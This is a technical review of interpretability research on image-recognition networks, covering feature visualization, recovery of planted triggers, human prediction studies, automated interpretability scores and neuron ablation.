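Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a neuron's visualization can be unrelated to how the neuron responds to photographs. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a neuron's visualization without changing the neuron's behaviour on the relevant test images, and they built networks in which this happens. In a modified InceptionV1, the visualizations of the final layer belonged to the wrong classes or showed an arbitrary image such as the Mona Lisa. The network classified 68.7 percent of ImageNet test photographs correctly, compared with 69.1 percent before the change. In a modified ResNet-50, all 512 neurons of one layer had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change.

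Networks modified to deceive matter most for audits, because a regulator cannot rely on visualizations of a network from a developer with something to hide. These networks are weaker evidence about ordinary, unmodified ones, for which Geirhos and colleagues devised a separate check. If a visualization of the class "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate mostly the same neurons in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

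They tested this on the final layer of an unmodified InceptionV1, where each neuron's class is known. They chose ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each. In every layer they measured how similarly two images activate the neurons, using a rank correlation r, and put the result on a scale set by photographs:

(r for visualization and photograph of the same class − r for photographs of different classes) / (r for photographs of the same class − r for photographs of different classes)

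A score of 1 means that a visualization of a cat resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their result better supports the narrower conclusion that a visualization should not be treated as a typical image of its class. They accept that a visualization can reasonably differ from photographs in the earliest layers, which respond to colours and edges, but the similarity score stayed low in middle layers too, where earlier work had found detectors for parts of objects. The parts shown in the visualization may still matter to the neuron. Photographs of one class share backgrounds and lighting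 as well as the object, and a visualization that isolates what excites the neuron would leave these out, which would lower its score. The test also covers only final-layer neurons. A curve detector in an early layer has far fewer layers between it and the pixels, so there is less opportunity for a visualization to excite it through a different path from the one photographs use.

Their practical advice is to use visualizations for forming hypotheses and not for confirming them, and to look at photographs alongside.

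### How much a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any version of the method can guarantee. They treat a neuron as a function f that turns a picture, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. The visualization gives a user the pictures with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, f_max and f_min. The user then has to predict f(x) for every other picture x.

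One rule needs no insight at all. The user always guesses the midpoint between f_max and f_min, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule has a better guarantee. For any prediction rule and any neuron f, there is another function f′ of the same type, with the same visualization, on which the rule is wrong for some picture by at least

(f′_max − f′_min) / 2

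The proof is easiest to follow with a single pixel. Suppose the activation is lowest, 0, when the pixel is 0, and highest, 1, when the pixel is 1. One possible function stays at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.5, then rises linearly to 1. Another rises linearly to 1 by the time the pixel reaches 0.5, then stays there. Both fit the visualization, but at 0.5 the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction the user makes there will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

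Both functions consist of straight pieces and never decrease, and a large enough ReLU network can reproduce either of them exactly, so knowing that f has these properties or comes from a neural network doesn't help. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the guaranteed error falls to a quarter of the range, but the user still can't reliably tell whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom. Knowing a limit on how steeply f can change helps only if the limit is tight. The user can fully recover only two of the ten types of function that Geirhos and colleagues list: constants, and straight lines in a single input.

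How far this applies to real networks depends on the assumptions, and several of them are remote from practice:

- The error is the worst over all possible pictures, nearly all of which look like static. A rule could fail badly there and work well on photographs.
- The user knows only the two extreme pictures and their activations. Researchers usually also have photographs, several visualizations and the weights. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a few more peaks would not help, since two functions can share those as well, but this argument does not cover the weights.
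- The theorem covers trained networks only in the sense that f′ is the best possible predictor for some set of training data. In the proof, that data consists of pictures drawn evenly from all combinations of pixel values. It is not ImageNet, and the proof does not involve gradient descent.

One assumption, however, makes the method look better than it is. The theorem assumes the user has the true maximum and minimum, but an actual search finds only a local optimum near its starting point.

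Whether a visualization reveals a first-layer neuron's weights depends on the penalty and the limits on pixel values. Before its nonlinearity, the neuron computes a weighted sum w · x plus a bias. If pixel values are measured from mid-grey and the penalty R(x) is the sum of their squares, the picture that maximises w · x − λR(x) is w/(2λ). This is the neuron's own filter at a different contrast, so the visualization reveals the weights completely. Under the theorem, weighted sums of several inputs are still among the functions that a user cannot always recover, because it assumes bounded pixel values and no penalty. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty could make these functions recoverable.

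It is an open question whether training gives deeper neurons functions like f or like the misleading f′. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that gradient descent could easily learn. But people shown visualizations predict better than chance which of two photographs excites a neuron more, which means many real neurons cannot be of the misleading kind. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee of success but not success in particular cases.

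It also suggests that neurons closer to a weighted sum should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 neurons of InceptionV1 by starting the search from photographs and measuring how sharply the direction of steepest increase turned between steps. Neurons with smaller turns at the beginning of the search tended to be easier for people to interpret (correlation −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path strays from a straight line, had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary.

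### Recovering planted triggers

Measuring how often the pictures mislead in practice, which a worst-case theorem cannot do, requires knowing the right answer in advance. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore built known errors into a network. They retrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, a few of which they had altered or relabelled, so that particular triggers made the network give a particular wrong class. For example, a smiley-face sticker led to "bullfrog", and a fork anywhere in the scene led to "cicada".

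There were 12 triggers: four stickers, four visual styles that cover the whole image (such as elephant skin), and four everyday objects. The stickers and styles worked on 82 to 100 percent of test images, and the objects on 31 to 43 percent. Each method produced ten pictures per trigger. Some methods also used ordinary photographs or an image generator, but none relied on images known to contain the trigger. A hundred people per method then looked at the pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

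| What people saw | Average over 12 triggers | Smiley sticker | Strawberry sticker | Fork | Elephant-skin style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualizations of the class score, frequency-space version | 12% | 12% | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Visualizations of the class score, pattern-network version | 37% | 97% | 1% | 83% | 0% |
| Visualizations of ten hidden neurons, pattern-network version | 24% | 31% | 3% | 39% | 8% |
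| Patches made by adjusting an image generator | 47% | 62% | 10% | 98% | 16% |
| Pictures from all nine methods together | 49% | 70% | 35% | 88% | 4% |

The methods in the first two rows maximise the same class scores in the same network but represent the picture differently. In the second, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours smooth shapes. That difference alone moved the average from chance level to 37 percent. What a visualization shows therefore depends heavily on the constraint, so a picture without a recognisable trigger is poor evidence that the network has none.

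The methods are also more erratic than the averages suggest. With the pattern network, nearly everyone identified the smiley, but only 1% identified the strawberry. That is far below chance, so the strawberry pictures pointed people to a wrong answer. A user could not have told from the pictures alone whether they were helpful or misleading.

For the hidden-neuron row, Casper and colleagues chose the ten neurons just before the output that most increased the target class's score when their activation was doubled. Visualisations of these neurons were less helpful than visualisations of the class score. This may be because a trigger affects the score through many neurons at once, each of which also responds to other things.

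The most successful single method used an image generator as a learned prior. It adjusted the generator's internal values to make a patch that, when pasted into photographs, pushed the network towards the target class. The resulting test images are closer to ordinary images than a picture optimised from noise is. No method worked in general for the styles.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition based on the same network, in which a refined version of the generator method beat the 49 percent record. Across the two rounds, researchers found successful methods for every sticker and every object, but still not for the styles. Entrants also had to find four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Two of the five entries identified all four, and both compared the altered network with a normal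 one to see what had changed. Researchers won't have that advantage when a flaw arose in ordinary training and every available network may share it.

The entry closest to plain feature visualization identified three triggers and misidentified the potted plant as a Christmas tree. Its developers had stopped maximising the class score directly because the strongest natural features of a class then obscured subtler ones, such as the triggers. This case, where the correct answer is known, shows that an image of only what produces the strongest response can hide other features.

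Casper and colleagues say that planted triggers are probably easier to find than real flaws, because the training that plants them creates an unusually strong link between trigger and class. They add that 12 triggers and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test. They were also studying class scores, whose intended meaning is known, whereas someone interpreting a hidden neuron has no list of eight options to choose from.

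### Sampling instead of maximising

The methods above look for the highest-scoring image, which may be strange even if the penalty describes natural images well. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but it will almost certainly never occur, because vastly more sequences have about 600 heads. Images have even more dimensions than this. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that maximising s(x) − λR(x) has the same problem, because it selects the peak of a distribution whose typical members look quite different.

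They propose to draw samples instead. Let p(x) be the probability of picture x among natural images. They look for the distribution that stays as close as possible to p while raising the average activation to a chosen level. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

where β ≥ 0 depends on the chosen level. At β = 0, this gives ordinary images. As β grows, images that excite the neuron become more common, but an image that never occurs naturally stays impossible. Suppose 1 percent of images have an activation of 5 and the rest have 0. With β = 1, each exciting image gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and such images make up 60 percent of the samples.

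In practice, the method uses a diffusion model in place of p. The model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the method predicts the finished image, computes how to raise the neuron's activation on that prediction, and changes the current image slightly in that direction.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, a recent image network, using 100 learned directions in one of its layers instead of single neurons. Four people and two AI models rated how clear the shared concept was in sets of four pictures, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made them. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO, a newer form of feature visualization that still optimises one image. The average activations were similar, at 16.2 and 16.5, so the clearer pictures did not produce a much weaker response.

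The ratings measure clarity rather than correctness, since raters did not have to predict the neuron's activation on new pictures. Raters were also told to give higher scores to more informative images, which favours a method that produces realistic ones. The ratings did not include real photographs, so the study does not show whether the samples are better than a neuron's top images. Sampling does address the first failure, the unnatural peak, and with a smaller β it can also show weaker responses. But it makes the older problem of the learned prior more pressing, because every picture now comes from the generator. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

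## Testing whether people can predict a neuron

Labels and synthesised images are meant to help people understand a neuron, but a convincing image can mislead them. Asking people whether a neuron looks interpretable would not reveal this, because the question has no wrong answer. Researchers therefore ask people to predict how the neuron responds to new photographs, then compare the predictions with its actual activations. Most of these studies use a forced choice between two options, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time.

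### Which photograph excites the neuron more

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that later studies adapted. On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine reference images that strongly excite a neuron in InceptionV1, and on the other side, nine that excite it least. Between them are two new photographs, one from each extreme of the neuron's range, and the participant picks the one they think excites it more. If the first nine images show wheels and the other nine show sky, the participant should choose a photograph of a lorry over one of a lake.

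In an experiment with ten participants, people chose correctly 82 percent of the time when the reference images were feature visualizations and 92 percent of the time when they were photographs. Without reference images they were close to chance, so the new photographs alone were not enough to find the answer. A second experiment with 23 participants found a wider gap, with 72 percent correct for feature visualizations and 91 percent for photographs. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than the others. Neurons that earlier work had presented as especially interpretable were not significantly easier to predict than randomly chosen ones.

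Photographs have an advantage here because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues respond that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. The photographs were more useful for that purpose, although the visualizations still helped a great deal.

People's opinions were a poor guide to how useful the visualizations were. When Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive they found the visualizations, the ratings varied widely between participants and were neutral on average. The researchers were also often surprised that people had found the right photograph for a difficult neuron. A correct choice therefore does not show that the participant could describe what the neuron responds to.

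### Predicting the effect of covering part of a picture

Someone can choose the lorry without knowing whether the neuron responds to its wheels or to the road. Feature visualization should help people tell which it is. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

The researchers took a photograph that strongly excites a neuron of InceptionV1, made two copies, and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the neuron's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the neuron more. The study had five conditions with 50 participants each, and every participant saw only one kind of reference image.

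People with no reference images were right 60 percent of the time. People shown visualizations were right 67 percent of the time, and those shown photographs or a mixture of the two did about as well. Photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch also gave no clear advantage. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the other participants.

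People can get 60 percent right by guessing what a neuron is likely to respond to. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered would be right 63 percent of the time, and so would choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied region. With reference images, people did only a few points better than these simple rules. The task itself accounts for part of the difficulty, since accuracy tended to be higher when the activations of the two copies differed more, and a square of fixed size may not fit the part of the image that matters. But these problems affect all the conditions equally, so they do not explain why visualizations were no better than photographs.

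### Nine networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, reused the original task to test whether newer networks are easier to understand. There was reason to expect they would be, because a larger network has more neurons, so fewer features need to share a neuron, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

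The researchers compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images with captions. The researchers picked 84 neurons at random from each network, and about 30 people judged each neuron. They collected more than 130,000 responses and kept 76,000 after quality checks.

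With photographs as references, people scored around 80 percent for every network, although the networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 percent. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and people scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet. With visualizations as references, scores were lower and tended to fall as network accuracy rose. Scores varied much more between individual neurons within a network than between network averages.

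### Less extreme photographs

The 80 percent accuracy also depends on using test photographs from the two ends of a neuron's range. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the reference images and repeated the experiment on two networks with less extreme test photographs. Accuracy dropped even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still excites the neuron more than 99 percent of the others do. It dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were visualizations. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The neurons that people predicted best with the most extreme photographs were not reliably the ones they predicted best with less extreme ones.

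One reason is that the easy version rarely penalises overly broad ideas of what a neuron responds to. A participant who thinks a pet neuron responds to all animals will still choose a dog over a lake, and the mistake matters only when the other photograph shows an animal that isn't a pet, such as a bear.

A harder test would be unfair if the neuron did something different at lower activations, because the reference images would not show it. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations form a single peak with a smooth tail, and took this as a sign that the neuron's behaviour does not change along the tail, but a smooth distribution can still contain very different pictures. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a ResNet-50 neuron that responds most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals. Nine reference photographs of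 skiing would not show that it also responds to dogs. So the drop in accuracy is partly due to missing information, but people who know only the top images lack that information in practice too.

### A computer in place of the participants

Human judgements are too expensive to collect for whole networks. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) instead used a standard measure of image similarity to answer the forced-choice questions. The measure's answers matched human answers moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet-50. A year later, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, used DreamSim, a newer measure that its developers had tuned to human judgements of similarity.

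For each new photograph q, the computer calculates

d(q) = (average similarity to the exciting references) − (average similarity to the weakly activating references)

If q₊ is the photograph that excites the neuron more and q₋ the other one, the probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α · [d(q₊) − d(q₋)])

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when the two photographs fit equally well. The constant α sets how much confidence a given difference produces. The researchers fitted it to human scores for 5 percent of the neurons that people had judged. The neuron's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 trials.

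Across the neurons from the 2023 study, this score correlated at 0.80 with the human one. With only about 30 people per neuron, random variation would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers also tested the score on neurons that nobody had judged. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 they selected the 42 neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and 236 new participants found the high-scoring neurons much easier than the low-scoring ones.

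Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The best neurons scored similarly in all networks, which differed mostly in how many neurons scored close to chance. Wider layers scored higher on average, as expected if features in narrow layers share neurons, but width also varies with depth and other design choices.

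Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked the score as a ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). The average was above chance before training began, apparently because the untrained neurons responded to colour. It rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined while the network's accuracy kept improving. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a falling score would mean only that pictures of the neurons' strongest responses had become harder to match, not that the neurons had become less organised.

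### Two objections

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) argue that neither the human nor the automated scores allow a fair comparison between networks.

Their first objection is that these studies tested raw neurons. If a network stores its features in overlapping directions, its neurons will look confusing even if the features are easy to understand. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers with 481 participants, found ResNet-50 more interpretable than VGG16, an older convolutional network, but only when people judged directions learned from the activations instead of single neurons. A comparison based on neurons can therefore measure how widely features are spread across neurons instead of how understandable the features are.

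The other objection is that participants can answer by elimination. If the weakly activating references show corn and one of the new photographs also shows corn, participants can choose the other photograph because they know something that fails to excite the neuron, without understanding what does excite it. Some participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues had already said that the weakly activating images were important to their choices.

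To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each neuron's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, people had scored 83 and 80 percent for these networks. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order.

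The control experiment shows that the baseline differs between networks, but the reversal depends on how one corrects for that difference. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline and gained 23, or 57.5 percent of the possible gain. The transformer could gain 46.4 points and gained 26.4, or 56.9 percent, so by this measure the two networks are practically equal. It is safer to conclude that differences of a few points in the older scores are weak evidence of which network is easier to understand.

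The automated score has the same weakness. Even if both new photographs are equally similar to the exciting references, p rises above 0.5 when the wrong one looks more like the weakly activating references. The score's close agreement with people does not rule out this weakness, because it was compared with their performance on the same task.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They also tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. These autoencoders rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list.

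They compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, are foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. Since a foundation model has no list of ImageNet categories, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's output. For every network, they used the same 559 images and selected the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction on each image. This gave 1,677 trials per network, covering about 500 to 1,300 different features.

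For each feature, participants saw a synthesised image, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps marking where in those photographs it is active. In the first task they clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to be. The score for this task, called localizability, depends on p, the share of the image's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and on m, the same share for the heatmap's average value:

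- if p is below m, the score is 0.5 · p/m
- otherwise, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m)

A click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest spot scores close to 1. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.5 when m is 0.5 and only 0.35 when m is 0.8, as it might be for a feature active in one small spot. The scale therefore penalizes concentrated features somewhat. It also doesn't correct for people simply clicking on the main object, which could raise their scores here as it could in the occlusion task.

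In the second task, participants described the feature in a short text and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP then measured how well the description fitted the active parts of the nine photographs (plausibility, with a chance level of 0.19), and a language model measured how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were (agreement). The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the scores for each network, with localizability as a percentage:

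| Network | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

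All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest localizability and agreement. This is a good reason not to treat people's confidence as evidence that they have understood.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. Selecting features by their importance for ImageNet categories may also favour networks trained on labels. The sparse autoencoders are less likely to explain the gap. Counting only the features that a second autoencoder also found changed the localizability scores by at most 3.3 points and left both label-trained networks ahead.

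Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and performance on classification, on marking out objects, or on grouping the parts of one object. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. Six networks are too few to establish that, because only a correlation stronger than about ±0.8 would have been significant. The correlations for the first two tasks were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, which is compatible with the negative correlation across 835 networks. Both studies give good reason to doubt that better networks are automatically easier to understand, but they don't show whether making features understandable requires giving up performance.

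Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher on all three measures of interpretability, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. The scoring scale works against such features, so it cannot have produced this result. However, the study used the same heatmaps to measure how concentrated a feature was and to score people's clicks, which could inflate the correlation with localizability. Agreement between descriptions was not scored from the heatmaps, and its correlation was the lowest of the three. Interpretability was also higher in networks whose broad groupings of objects were more like people's, and the study had too few networks to separate the two influences. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored well above DINOv2 on localizability, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

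### Predicting a response and explaining its use

The 2026 study selected features by their contribution to a prediction, which brings it closer to testing what the network uses. The 2023 study picked neurons at random, and its score does not depend on how the rest of the network uses a neuron's output, so a neuron that detects umbrellas could score 100 percent even if its outgoing weights were all zero.

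Even when a network does use a neuron, the images that activate the neuron most may have little to do with its role in the network. Oikarinen and Weng set the neurons of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5 percent of its total effect. The neuron's effect on each of them was about seven times its effect on a typical photograph, but 100 photographs were far too few to make up most of the total. Someone who predicts a neuron perfectly on those 100 photographs may still not know what it contributes on the other 49,900.

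## Switching neurons off

Researchers use ablation to find out what a neuron contributes to a network's output. They replace the neuron's activation with a value that does not depend on the image (Oikarinen and Weng used zero), then run the test images again and see how the output changes. In a convolutional network, they replace the activations of the whole channel. They keep the weights fixed because retraining could let other neurons take over the ablated neuron's role.

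### The replacement value

The next layer needs some number from the neuron, so the researchers have to choose one. The usual choices are zero, the neuron's average over many images (mean ablation), and its activation on another image picked at random (resample ablation). Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on the one picture in ten that shows a wheel and 0 on the rest, so its average is 1:

| Replacement | Value | Pictures whose activation changes | Average squared change |
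|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 10 |
| Average | 1 | 100% | 9 |
| Another image | 0 or 10 | 18% | 18 |

Setting the neuron to zero removes the wheel signal and changes nothing else. Replacing its activation with the average makes the smallest squared change, but it adds a faint wheel signal to every picture without a wheel, at a level the neuron never produces. Resampling uses only real activations, but on 9 percent of the pictures it adds a strong wheel signal where there is no wheel.

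Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that switching off a neuron can damage a network's performance. Deletion removes information about the picture. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network process the picture as if it were a different one. Spoofing can also give later layers a combination of activations that no training picture produced. Training never adjusted those layers for such combinations, so their output may be meaningless, in which case the damage is little evidence about the neuron.

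To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and cannot do less damage on average than the best one. Any extra damage from another method must therefore come from spoofing. They tested this on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, a language model. For the median component, the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33 percent as much as replacing it with its average, and 18 percent as much as resampling.

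Zero was the worst of these replacement values in GPT-2, but it can work well in an image network. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting many channels of a convolutional network to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. A likely reason is that a ReLU neuron often outputs zero anyway. Language model components have no such default value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary for them, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows that zero is neutral only if it lies midway between a unit's values for the two competing answers.

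Replacing a neuron's output disturbs the network even when the replacement value is well chosen, and some places in a network are sensitive to any disturbance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested for this sensitivity in networks that combine attention with another way of mixing information between patches. They ablated one attention or mixing block by replacing its output with its average, then applied the same change with its channels shuffled, which made it equally large but unrelated to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision network, ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the two effects often differed. In its first layer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by 1.4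 points and the shuffled one by 10.1. These experiments ablated whole blocks, but the same doubt applies to neurons, so a loss of accuracy is more informative when researchers compare it with the loss from a random change of the same size.

### Selective neurons and damage

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether the most selective neurons are also the ones a network needs most. They measured selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience:

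class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on its preferred class, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on ski resorts and 2 on other scenes scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the averages are the same for all classes, and 1 if the neuron is active for only one class. A neuron can be informative and still have a low score. If 50 of 100 classes are animals, a neuron that outputs 6 for every animal and 0 for the other classes perfectly separates animals from everything else, but scores only 0.34.

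Morcos and colleagues set each neuron to zero in turn and measured the change in the loss on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons again did no more damage than removing others. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons, or synthesising images to excite them, may be misleading.

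They also found that networks that had memorised their training images relied more on single directions. To force memorisation, they shuffled some or all of the training labels, so those images had no pattern to learn. They then removed neurons in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. Accuracy fell after fewer removals in networks trained on shuffled labels than in networks trained on correct ones. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood more removals than the five that did worst. The researchers suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit something the network's accuracy depends on. Noise in random directions also hurt the memorising networks more, so the effect isn't specific to neurons.

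*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that a memorised example often depends on a small set of neurons, which may be spread over several layers. It also describes a modified training method that confines memorisation to chosen neurons. Removing those neurons cut accuracy on mislabelled digits from 100 to 0.1 percent and had little effect on accuracy for correctly labelled ones.

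### Small losses overall, large losses for one class

The finding about selectivity depends on averaging the damage over all classes. Suppose a network has 100 equally common classes, and removing one neuron lowers accuracy by 30 points in one class and has no effect on the others. Overall accuracy falls by 30/100, or 0.3 points. If removing a second neuron lowers accuracy by 1 point in every class, overall accuracy falls by 1 point. The second neuron then looks more than three times as important, although no class depends on it much.

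In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that removing one neuron can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They removed a neuron that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Those two classes account for about 0.1 points of the overall loss. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half the neurons in the last convolutional layer, when removed individually, reduced accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

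Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since with 200 test images per class some accuracies will fall by chance. The researchers therefore removed random directions as a comparison, by rotating the layer's output, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating it back. Removing a neuron generally did more damage to its worst-affected class than removing a random direction.

Their results also agree with those of Morcos and colleagues. Removing more selective neurons reduced overall accuracy less but hurt the worst-affected class more. The concepts a neuron matches also help predict how the network uses it. A simple classifier used Network Dissection's overlap scores to predict which of the 365 classes would suffer most from a neuron's removal. It was right for 39 percent of neurons in two networks it had not been trained on.

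Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined small groups of neurons in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They took the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 512 neurons, and ranked the neurons by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts. The top four detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then used new images to test how well the network told ski resorts from other scenes, with guessing at 50 percent:

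| Neurons removed | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty neurons were thus nearly enough for the network to recognise a ski resort, and without them it could barely do so. Removing the top 20 neurons for each of the other classes had a similar effect, leaving an average accuracy of 53.0 percent.

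The neurons that were important to many classes also matched labelled concepts more closely than those important to one class or none. This helps explain why class selectivity is a poor guide to importance. A neuron that responds only to snow could help the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, and each extra class lowers its class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not measured selectivity for features other than classes.

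### Forcing neurons on

Removing a neuron tests whether the network needs it, and forcing it on tests whether its activity is enough to produce an effect. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues did both in image generators, which turn a list of random numbers into a picture. A generator's neurons are active before the picture exists, so a "tree neuron" helps to draw trees rather than detect them.

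They defined the average causal effect of a set of neurons on an object as

(share of pixels showing the object with the neurons forced on) − (share with the neurons set to zero)

and adjusted it for how common the object is. Objects tended to depend on several neurons, so the researchers searched for sets with a large combined effect. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 neurons removed most of the people, and other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. The researchers suggest that the generator has learned that a conference room always has chairs.

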